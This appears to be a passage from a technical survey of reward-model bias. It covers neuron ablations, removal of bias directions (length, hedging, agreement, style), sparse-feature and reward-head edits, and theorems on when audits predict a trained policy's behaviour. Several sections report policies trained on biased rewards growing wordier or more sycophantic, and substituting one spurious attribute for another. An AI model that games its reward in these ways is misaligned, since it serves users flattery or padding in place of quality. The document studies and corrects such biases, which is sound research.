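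The features had a more practical use in selecting training data. The team ranked preference pairs by the difference in their safety features, reversed the labels of the top 5% and trained a new model. They compared this with other ways of choosing the pairs. For the smaller model, the accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
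| 5% at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| 5% chosen by GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| 5% chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Reversing pairs chosen by their features damaged safety the most and left chat intact. The internal readings were therefore better than GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the text at identifying training pairs on which the model's safety judgements depended. That comparison may be unfair to external measurement, since GPT-4o-mini's ratings may have reflected overall quality more than safety. The experiment also changes the training data rather than the features, so it doesn't show that a trained model uses these features to compute its scores.

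### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, intervened on individual neurons, the units inside feed-forward steps. They trained 54 small reward models from six GPT-2 and SmolLM2 base models. A third were trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a third on the harmlessness part, and a third on both. For the internal reading, they assigned to each objective the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its data.

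Setting these neurons to zero lowered the harmlessness models' scores on harmlessness tests by an average of 12 percentage points, and the helpfulness models' scores on helpfulness tests by 7. It also raised the helpfulness models' scores on harmlessness tests by about 5 points. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote their own objective and often suppress the other.

The first half of that conclusion has some support, but general damage could explain the second. The pattern is clearest on XSTest, which contains both dangerous requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. The percentages show how often the models gave the better response a higher score:

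| Reward models | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, intact | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Harmlessness, after ablation | 71.2% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness, intact | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Helpfulness, after ablation | 27.5% | 70.1% |

Before ablation, one group almost always favoured refusals and the other almost always favoured answers. Ablation moved all four results towards 50%, the accuracy expected from random scores. The same happened on nearly all the other tests with two responses. Damaging a model with an accuracy of 5.8% would probably raise its accuracy, so an improvement on the opposing objective isn't evidence that the neurons were suppressing it.

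Results on held-out HH-RLHF pairs also suggest general damage. The largest SmolLM2 harmlessness model's accuracy fell from about 74% to 52%, close to guessing. Ablating random neurons did less harm, but this is a weak control because zeroing a highly active neuron changes the network more than zeroing a quiet one. A fairer control would ablate other neurons that are equally active on the same data. In GPT-2 Large, however, ablating the chosen neurons barely changed accuracy.

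The ablation method made a large difference. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average instead of zero gave accuracies that varied widely between training runs. In the smaller of the two SmolLM2 models below 1 billion parameters, for instance, the helpfulness model averaged 34% with this method and 61% with zeros. Tanwar and Atanasova chose zeros because the results were more stable. But stable results aren't necessarily a better measure of what the neurons do, because a badly damaged model can consistently score close to chance.

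The study also compared the two objectives' lists of neurons, which overlapped by about 50% (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one). Randomly chosen lists with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. In the models trained on both objectives, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while ablating neurons that were on only one list lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons may have had a larger effect partly because there were more of them. If the lists are equally long, a 50% overlap means there are twice as many shared neurons as neurons unique to each list.

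Patching provides better evidence that the shared neurons carry information about the objectives. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the neurons' activations into a mixed model, first from a helpfulness model and then from a harmlessness model. They scored each test +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.500 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. If no test scored 0, opposite changes outnumbered matching ones by three to one for the shared neurons.

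General damage doesn't easily explain this result, because damage from two similar patches should tend to change accuracy in the same direction, as it did with random neurons. The activations probably differ in a way that affects the mixed model's scores. On helpfulness tests, however, the averages were −0.039 for shared neurons and +0.088 for random ones, so the evidence for a conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tests. High activation helped locate neurons that affected the score but did not predict whether changing them would raise or lower the score.

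## Removing a concept from a reward model and measuring the scores again

Researchers who find a bias in a reward model often try to correct it by removing a direction, a set of neurons or a set of features. This also tests whether the removed part explains the bias. If an internal direction accounts for a model's preference for long answers, removing it should weaken that preference on new responses without changing the model's other judgements. The test needs new responses because removing a difference in means always closes the average score gap on the responses used to compute it.

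### Five reward models and one kind of edit

Fein and colleagues ran the broadest set of these tests, on five reward models: three from the second Skywork generation (Llama with 8 billion parameters and Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI, and the old DeBERTa model. For each suspected bias, they wrote contrasting responses, read the final hidden state at the last token, and scaled the difference in means to length one to get a direction. They then ablated this direction, and in one test they varied the removal strength α, where α = 1 is ordinary ablation. If a bias needed several directions, they made these perpendicular to one another before ablating them.

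| Bias | Examples with the attribute | Examples without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct solution, padded | The same solution, concise |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", then the answer | "The answer is", then the answer |
| Position | The correct answer, listed at one position among the options | The correct answer, listed elsewhere |
| Agreement | The answer the user suggested | A different answer |

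For every concept except length, the questions came from four datasets covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. The team computed directions from 500 questions in three of the datasets and 1,172 in the fourth, and tested them on the remaining questions.

### Length

For the length test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem. The team picked an incorrect solution and a correct one of similar length, and padded the correct one as described earlier. If padding has no effect, a reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often with or without it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model preferred the correct solution, and the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2. Each arrow goes from the unedited model's value to the value after the length direction was removed.

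| Reward model | Concise solution preferred | Padded solution preferred | Correlation on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 0.611 → 0.067 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8 billion | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 0.369 → 0.441 |
| Skywork Llama, 8 billion | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 0.267 → 0.305 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 0.296 → 0.305 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 0.465 → 0.496 |

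DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was padded. All four newer models did worse with padded solutions, including the Skywork Llama model, whose accuracy dropped by 7.5 points. Length may not be the only cause, since a rewrite that nearly triples a solution's length can also add mistakes or repetition.

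Removing the direction closed almost the whole gap in DeBERTa and about three quarters of it in three of the newer models. In the Skywork Llama model, the gap only shrank from 7.5 to 5.5 points, and the change in accuracy on padded solutions was not statistically significant. A gap can remain because removal equalises average scores, while accuracy measures how many correct solutions outscore an incorrect one. If padding lowers scores a lot on some problems and only a little on others, accuracies can differ even when the average scores are equal.

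RewardBench 2 is a harder test because its prompts cover far more than mathematics. In DeBERTa, a direction computed from padded mathematics solutions accounted for nearly all of the correlation between length and score. In the newer models, the correlation was already positive, and removing the direction increased it.

A positive correlation and a penalty for padding can coexist because responses can be long for different reasons. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points for every hundred words of useful content and subtracts 0.3 for every hundred words of padding. If content and padding vary independently, and content has three times the variance, the slope of the score on total length is

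(3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.3.

Without the penalty, the slope is (3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. Padded solutions isolate the second effect, while the longer responses in RewardBench 2 may contain more of what the prompt asked for. The RewardBench 2 correlation also pools responses to different prompts. Within sets of answers to the same prompt, the Skywork Llama model's correlation was only 0.134 for everyday instructions and 0.022 for mathematics.

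If the direction represents padding, the earlier algebra predicts the increases in the newer models. Fein and colleagues wanted length to make no difference to the score when correctness is fixed, not a correlation of zero. By that standard, the edit worked well in three of the newer models and poorly in the Skywork Llama model.

They call that model's increase from 0.267 to 0.305 statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals overlap. However, the interval printed for 0.305 is 0.256 to 0.298, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Overlap is also too strict a test here, because both correlations come from the same responses.

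The edit lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% averaged over the five models. The formal test only ruled out a loss of more than five points, which is about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard. The benchmark can't show whether the edit damaged DeBERTa, whose length correlation changed the most, because its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing both before the edit (26.4%) and after it (24.2%).

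### Choosing the best of 64 answers

A reward model used for best-of-N sampling only has to compare answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 512 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. They computed new length directions from 293 other AlpacaEval prompts, using the two longest and two shortest answers to each. For comparison, they also tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that estimates how scores vary with length across all responses and subtracts that trend.

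The correlations in the table are averages within prompts. The win rates show how often a judge model preferred the corrected reward model's chosen answer over the original's, after a statistical adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, direction removed | Correlation, trend subtracted | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, trend subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
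| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

With all the prompts pooled, subtracting the trend reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three positive correlations became negative. The pooled trend evidently included differences between prompts, which don't affect the choice among answers to one prompt.

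Removing the direction brought all five within-prompt correlations closer to zero. The chosen answers improved slightly for four models but got worse for the AllenAI model. This model had slightly favoured shorter answers, and the direction came from naturally long and short answers, so the edit may have removed other differences that were useful for judging answers.

On 807 mathematics questions, again with 64 answers each, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points. In both experiments, the directions came from the same kind of prompts as the test, with answers by the same small language model. The experiments show that the edit works on new prompts of the same kind, but they do not test whether the direction from padded solutions transfers to best-of-N sampling.

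### Hedging, stated confidence and position

All five models penalised hedging. Adding a hedge to a correct answer lowered the rate at which it beat an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In mathematics, the Skywork Llama model scored a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one in only 0.7% of cases. Removing the hedging direction raised that figure to 60.2% and left no model with an average penalty above 1.8 points.

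Removal makes the average scores of hedged and plain answers roughly equal, so a result near 50% is unsurprising. It is more informative to look at which answers still score higher in their plain version. Fein and colleagues compared questions that a reward model could answer correctly without any hedging with questions that it could not. On exam questions from the MMLU dataset, before removal, the Skywork Llama model scored the plain version of a correct answer higher almost every time in both groups. After removal, it did so for 65% of the questions it could answer and 34% of those it could not. The hidden states therefore contained a signal related to the model's competence, which the general penalty for hedging had masked. The other models showed the same pattern on average, with exceptions on some datasets.

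On RewardBench 2, removing the hedging direction changed which response won in 257 comparisons. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10, without knowing which one the edited model preferred. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40, so the direction seems to capture hedging outside the question-answering datasets.

But the direction probably contains more than hedging. In one of the Skywork models, removing it cut the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2. Fein and colleagues interpret smaller gaps as a sign that the edits removed spurious influences. Hedging alone is unlikely to account for three quarters of the gap on a general benchmark, so the direction may also carry general quality. The model's accuracy barely changed, presumably because the rest of the hidden state produces much the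 same ranking. A developer who trained a policy on the edited scores would still have to adjust the drift penalty, because the score differences are much smaller.

The stated-confidence test added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. Fein and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation and varied the removal strength α:

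| Reward model | Original | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen, 8 billion | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork Llama | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled calibration in the larger Qwen model but cut it by more than half in both Llama models. In the Llama models, the directions must have carried useful information about whether an answer was right. At α = 1.5, the edit reverses the sign of what it was meant to remove, which explains the poor results in that column. The best α for each model comes from the test results, so a developer who had to choose it in advance would probably see smaller gains.

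Among the successful removals, position showed the weakest results. The team moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions and measured how much accuracy varied. On the mathematics questions, removal cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The Skywork Llama model's standard deviation went from 7.6 to 7.7, and it hardly changed on the other datasets either. When the options appeared in a sentence instead, the Skywork model was 24.3 points more accurate in mathematics with the correct option first than last, and removal reduced this gap only to 19.1 points.

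### Agreement and model-specific style

Removing the agreement direction led to a trade-off that the other edits mostly avoided. The table shows the percentage of the time that two of the models adopted a user's wrong suggestion on questions they could answer correctly alone, and a user's correct suggestion on questions they could not.

| Dataset | Skywork Qwen 8B, wrong suggestion | Skywork Qwen 8B, right suggestion | AllenAI, wrong suggestion | AllenAI, right suggestion |
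|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (mathematics) | 25.2 → 22.3 | 35.3 → 26.9 | 75.6 → 88.7 | 96.3 → 27.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.9 → 19.4 | 45.2 → 38.2 | 50.0 → 36.2 | 82.6 → 37.2 |
| PlausibleQA (trivia) | 19.5 → 15.3 | 36.9 → 20.7 | 26.5 → 23.2 | 70.1 → 27.5 |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 36.5 → 16.0 | 57.0 → 16.8 | 55.4 → 52.4 | 78.0 → 19.6 |

In every row, the models lost more agreement with correct users than with incorrect ones. On mathematics, the AllenAI model adopted wrong suggestions more often after removal than before. Across all five models, removal never substantially reduced agreement with incorrect users without also reducing agreement with correct ones.

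Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the hidden states. The design of the contrast also made a trade-off likely. It compares agreeing with disagreeing regardless of whether the user is right, so the resulting direction represents agreement in general. Removing that direction takes away the reward for agreeing with a user who is right as well as one who is wrong. A developer would want to remove only the reward for agreeing with a wrong user, which depends on both agreement and correctness.

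The other unsolved bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 chatbot responses was, per byte of text, according to ten language models. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's value, to measure how much more probable the response was under that model than under the others. Finally, they correlated this difference with the reward scores.

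The average size of the correlations was about 0.1, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned relatively high probability, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The Skywork Llama model gave lower scores to text typical of the two Llama-2 models (−0.18 and −0.21). The reward models did not simply give higher scores to text typical of related models. For example, the smallest Qwen reward model had a correlation of −0.05 with the Qwen3 model of the same size.

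These correlations could partly reflect quality, because text that a newer model finds more probable than older models do may be better. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple linear correction would not work, because style is entangled with content and its effect may depend on the prompt. That is plausible, but they base it on the correlations and a separate probing experiment. They did not test it by removing a style direction and scoring the responses again.

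### Is the complexity in the concept or in the probe?

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position "low-complexity" biases, and agreement and style "high-complexity" ones. For evidence beyond the success or failure of removal, they ran one round of the procedure from *Amnesic Probing*, removing a logistic probe's direction from the final hidden states and fitting a second probe. If a concept lies along one direction, the first AUROC should be near 1 and the second near 0.5. The ranges across the five reward models were:

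| Contrast | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Agreement with a wrong user or a right one | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |
| Style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |

The line between simple and complex concepts is not sharp. Removal lowered the AUROC for style from 0.66 to 0.54 in the AllenAI model, and the AUROC for position from 0.65 to 0.52 in DeBERTa. These results are nearly the same, although style is classed as complex and position as simple. After removal, the highest AUROC in the table was 0.77, for length in the smallest Qwen model.

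The row for agreement also measures something different from the removal experiment. The direction the team removed separates agreement from disagreement, while the probes had to separate agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones. The probes' poor results suggest that these two kinds of agreement look alike at the final hidden state. Agreement may still lie along a single direction, in which case the problem is that both kinds share it.

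A high second AUROC doesn't prove that a concept occupies several directions either. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that making a response long moves the hidden state by (1, 0) and making it detailed moves it by (0.6, 0.8). In balanced data, a least-squares probe for length points along (1, −0.75). Removing that direction leaves only the position along (0.6, 0.8). This position rises by 0.6 for a long response and by 1 for a detailed one, so a second probe can still detect length with an AUROC of 0.75, even though length moves the state in only one direction. If the difference in means had been removed instead, a linear probe could no longer have detected length.

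"High-complexity" therefore seems to describe the combination of a concept, a contrast and a removal method. Agreement is difficult largely because a developer wants to remove agreement with users who are wrong but keep agreement with users who are right. Computing a direction only from users who are wrong, then testing it on users who are right, would show more clearly whether the hidden states allow this. We won't know how well a linear edit works for style until someone tries one.

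### Three other ways to choose what to remove

Three other methods from 2026 edit different parts of the network. CIRM, by Shinoda and colleagues, fixes the activations of selected neurons. SteerRM, by Sun, Yu and colleagues, switches off a few features of a sparse autoencoder. BiasReducer, by Liu and colleagues, changes the reward head.

| Method | What it edits | How it chooses the edit |
|---|---|---|
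| Fein and colleagues' projection | The last token's final hidden state | Difference in means between contrasting responses |
| CIRM | Neurons, mostly in early layers | Correlation between a neuron's activation and a measured attribute |
| SteerRM | Ten sparse autoencoder features in the first ten layers | Large and consistent differences between Markdown and plain text |
| BiasReducer | The weight vector w | Covariance between attribute and score, together with the size of the edit's effect |

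CIRM starts with the same kind of measurement as attribute regression. Shinoda and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation at the last token for 500 RewardBench examples and correlated it with five attributes, including length, paragraph breaks and bold text. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median activations. After tuning the number of neurons for each attribute, they edited 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of its neurons) and 1,900 in FsfairX (less than 0.1%).

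The edit had almost no effect on length bias in FsfairX, the model where that bias was clearer. Accuracy on pairs where the better response is shorter went from 77.9% to 78.0%. Subtracting one point from the score per thousand characters raised it to 85.1%. This lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response is longer, but overall accuracy was still higher than with CIRM (89.7% compared with 86.8%). When FsfairX labeled new training data, it chose the longer response in 63.2% of pairs before the edit and 63.4% after it. GRM's figure fell from 54.9% to 51.7%, so editing more neurons may have helped there. Correlation with length was evidently not enough to find the neurons behind FsfairX's length bias.

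Language models trained on the edited FsfairX's labels nevertheless improved. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8% to 39.5% for a Llama-3 chat model and from 55.3% to 57.8% for a Gemma-2 model. FsfairX's preference for length had not changed, so reduced length bias cannot explain these gains. Better results from a debiased model therefore don't prove that the edit removed the bias it targeted.

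### Switching off Markdown features

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out the formatting without changing the words. They ran both versions through a reward model and split its hidden states into features, using autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the underlying language model. They scored each feature by its average difference between the two versions, divided by how much that difference varied between pairs. The highest-scoring features were mostly in the first few layers, and one responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text. At test time, the team set the top ten features to zero and rebuilt the hidden states from the remaining features.

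The test used six Llama-based reward models and RM-Bench, which has three versions of each comparison. The incorrect response has better formatting in the Hard version, the correct response has better formatting in the Easy version, and both have matching formatting in the Normal version. After the removal, average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.5% on Hard, fell from 88.1% to 83.0% on Easy, and fell by one percentage point on Normal.

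This pattern is better evidence than a gain on Hard alone. If formatting had no effect on the scores, accuracy should be about the same in all three versions. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so the ten features account for about 30% of it. This 30% estimate includes any effect of rebuilding the hidden states, which changes the scores even when every feature stays on.

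The team also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the hidden states at each target layer. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. But this subtraction probably removes too much. Much of the difference at one layer carries over to the next, so subtracting the full difference at several layers removes it several times. In the first-generation Skywork model, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard, as if the model had begun to penalise formatting. Fein and colleagues' single projection at the final hidden state caused no such drop, though they tested different biases.

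Features found in one model did not have the same effect in another. Switching off the Skywork model's features in a reward model from the Tulu 3 project raised Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy fell by ten percentage points. The features exist in both models, but the Tulu model seems to use them for more than formatting.

### Editing the reward head

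BiasReducer edits the reward head separately for each of seven attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy. Each edit reduces the head's component along C, the covariance of the hidden state with the autoencoder coordinate that tracks the attribute. BiasReducer sets the strength λ of each edit to the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than two points.

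For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes twice without using any preference labels. One ranking uses the covariance between the coordinate and the original score, and the other uses the average change in score that the edit causes. The method adds the two ranks and applies either the best edit or a combination of up to four. Liu and colleagues compared both versions with two ways of training the reward model further, one on reshuffled preference data and one on controlled rewrites. Average accuracies over five reward models were:

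| Benchmark | Original | Reshuffled data | Controlled rewrites | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

The combined edits gained 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on average, but the gains varied widely between models. On Arena-StyleConflict, RM-Mistral-7B gained 35.8 points, while the 3-billion-parameter GRM gained 7.4. On JudgeBiasBench, training on reshuffled data beat BiasReducer for two of the five models.

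Gains on Arena-StyleConflict can come from reversing a bias as well as removing it, because people preferred the shorter response in every pair. BiasReducer can reverse a bias because it allows λ to go up to 2. At λ = 1, the score no longer covaries with the coordinate on the source data, and above 1 the covariance changes sign. For the Skywork Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, the length edit gained 4.0 points at λ = 1 and 16.4 at the strength BiasReducer chose, which was at least 1.5, so most of the gain came from reversing the covariance. RM-Bench-Hard has the same weakness when reported without the Easy version, because it also contains only pairs in which the better response has less elaborate styling.

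The ablations raise doubts about whether the edits remove the attributes they are named after. Without the training signal that ties each coordinate to natural differences in its attribute, the average correlation between the coordinates and those differences fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The combined edits still raised scores by 7.1 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict, though only 2.8 on JudgeBiasBench. For the 8-billion-parameter GRM, an edit for sycophancy gained 11.5 points on Arena-StyleConflict, compared with 8.4 for the single edit that BiasReducer selected, so the "sycophancy" direction in this model apparently includes a good deal of style.

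Using both rankings helped to find useful edits. Liu and colleagues checked 35 combinations of model and bias on JudgeBiasBench. The combined ranking included the best available edit in 86% of them, compared with 71% for the covariance alone and 74% for the edit's effect alone. A random choice of four edits would include it in 57%. However, the covariance alone improved accuracy on this benchmark by 7.4 points, slightly more than the combined ranking (6.9), while the effect alone improved it by only 3.0. One reason may be that the effect measure counts any change in score, including an equal shift for every response, which changes no comparisons.

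On two of the three benchmarks, edits chosen for that benchmark gained at least five points more than a fixed edit, the one that had worked best on the source data. On RM-Bench-Hard, the fixed edit gained slightly more, 6.6 points compared with 6.2.

Liu and colleagues also tested the edited RM-Mistral-7B on new responses using best-of-N sampling. The original and edited models chose from the same answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers they chose. With 256 answers per prompt from a Qwen3 model, the combined edits cut the average length of the chosen answers from 265 words to 228 and the share that were needlessly wordy from 65% to 59%. Quality barely changed (4.96 and 4.97 out of 10). With answers from a Llama-3.2 model, the needlessly wordy share fell from 74% to 62%, and quality changed little.

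The team then trained both language models with each version of the reward model and judged their answers to 100 new prompts:

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Quality (1 to 10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
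| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training with the original reward model made both policies wordier, and the edit prevented most of this in Qwen3 and all of it in Llama-3.2 without lowering quality. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, because the original and edited versions differ by four responses for one policy and eight for the other.

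## Whether the findings hold when a policy is optimised against the reward

A developer can get consistent results from a regression, a probe and an ablation on the same responses and still be wrong about what training will do. An audit tests the reward model on existing responses, but training produces a policy that writes different ones, because it learns to write whatever scores highly. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with BiasReducer improved on the attributes they measured, but a correction can also change attributes that nobody is measuring. Lamparth and colleagues give the fullest account of this problem.

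### A correction fits the responses used to compute it

The standard correction subtracts an attribute from the score in proportion to its regression coefficient. This always brings the coefficient to zero on the audit responses, but it may not on a trained policy's responses.

In the earlier example, the model's score rises by one point per hundred words up to 400 words and falls at the same rate beyond that. An analyst who audits it on responses of 100 to 400 words will subtract one point per hundred words, which makes the score flat over that range. Beyond 400 words, this correction changes the slope from −1 to −2 points per hundred words, so a policy that mostly writes 500-word answers would face a length penalty twice as steep.

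The choice of audit data can reverse the direction of a correction. In a simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a score that depended partly on the square of the targeted attribute. The attribute's coefficient was 1.0 when the audit responses were centred on the starting policy's average, and −1.4 when they were centred 1.5 standard deviations lower. With the same reward model and starting policy, the correction based on the first coefficient lowered the true quality of the trained policy's responses, while the correction based on the second raised it.

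### Success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effect by comparing two policies trained from the same starting point with the same drift penalty, one on the original score and one on the corrected score. They look at the changes in average true quality and in every spurious attribute other than the targeted one. An attribute is spurious if it gives no further information about true quality once the prompt and the other attributes are fixed.

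| Average true quality | Other spurious attributes stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"Substitution" can happen because training still pushes the policy towards high scores after a correction has removed one easy way to get them. If the correction targets length and the reward model also favours a confident tone, the policy may write more confident responses instead of longer ones.

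Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the attribute carried useful information about quality. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only a fraction of the correction and training again. If some fraction gives better responses than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removed useful information.

### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

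Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit response. The result applies to accuracy, correlations, regression coefficients and any combination of them.

The proof is an example with three attributes, which we can call length, confidence and quality. True quality is the third attribute alone, but the reward model's score is length + confidence + quality. In the audit responses, the three attributes are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The correction subtracts length from the score, leaving confidence + quality.

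The starting policy's responses also have means of 0 and variances of 1, but length may be correlated with the other two attributes. Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β). If the attributes follow bell curves and the score weights them by the vector c, this moves their means from zero to

Σc/β,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the attributes in the starting policy's responses. The correction changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), so the difference between the two trained policies is

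change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β.

With β = 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
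| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same audit responses, reward model and correction, so each audit score is the same in every row. Internal methods, such as a probe, a cosine with w or an ablation on the audit responses, would give identical results across rows for the same reason.

The third row isn't "substitution" in the usual sense, because the correction reduced both spurious attributes, length and confidence. It still counts because the definition includes any change in the second attribute, in either direction. The proof holds regardless, since reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence makes confidence rise by 0.5 and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. But a developer who uses the taxonomy should report the direction of each change, because a correction that also makes a policy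 less overconfident isn't really a failure.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for the score and drift penalty, and that each exchange is one prompt and one response. Rewards and attributes must be bounded, which the proof ensures by cutting off the extremes of the bell curves. No attribute may be an exact combination of the others, and each must be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Real attributes can violate the last condition, as when a five-word answer leaves little room for exclamation marks. The bell curves and the linear score only make the example easy to calculate.

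A more important condition is that the audit responses come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If a developer audits the starting policy's own responses and knows β, they can weight each response by e^(r/β), rescale the weights within each prompt, and estimate what both trained policies would produce. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The estimate is poor if training concentrates on responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because it then depends on a few samples.

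The theorem shows that audits can fail, but not how often they do. On that question, Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning. Audit scores were therefore informative in that experiment, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies.

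Audits based on rankings also miss changes of scale. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, so a policy may behave differently simply because the drift penalty has become stronger or weaker relative to the reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after a correction, or rescaling the corrected scores to match the original spread.

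### Measuring the policy's own responses

A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and all the spurious attributes in the responses of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows which data to collect.

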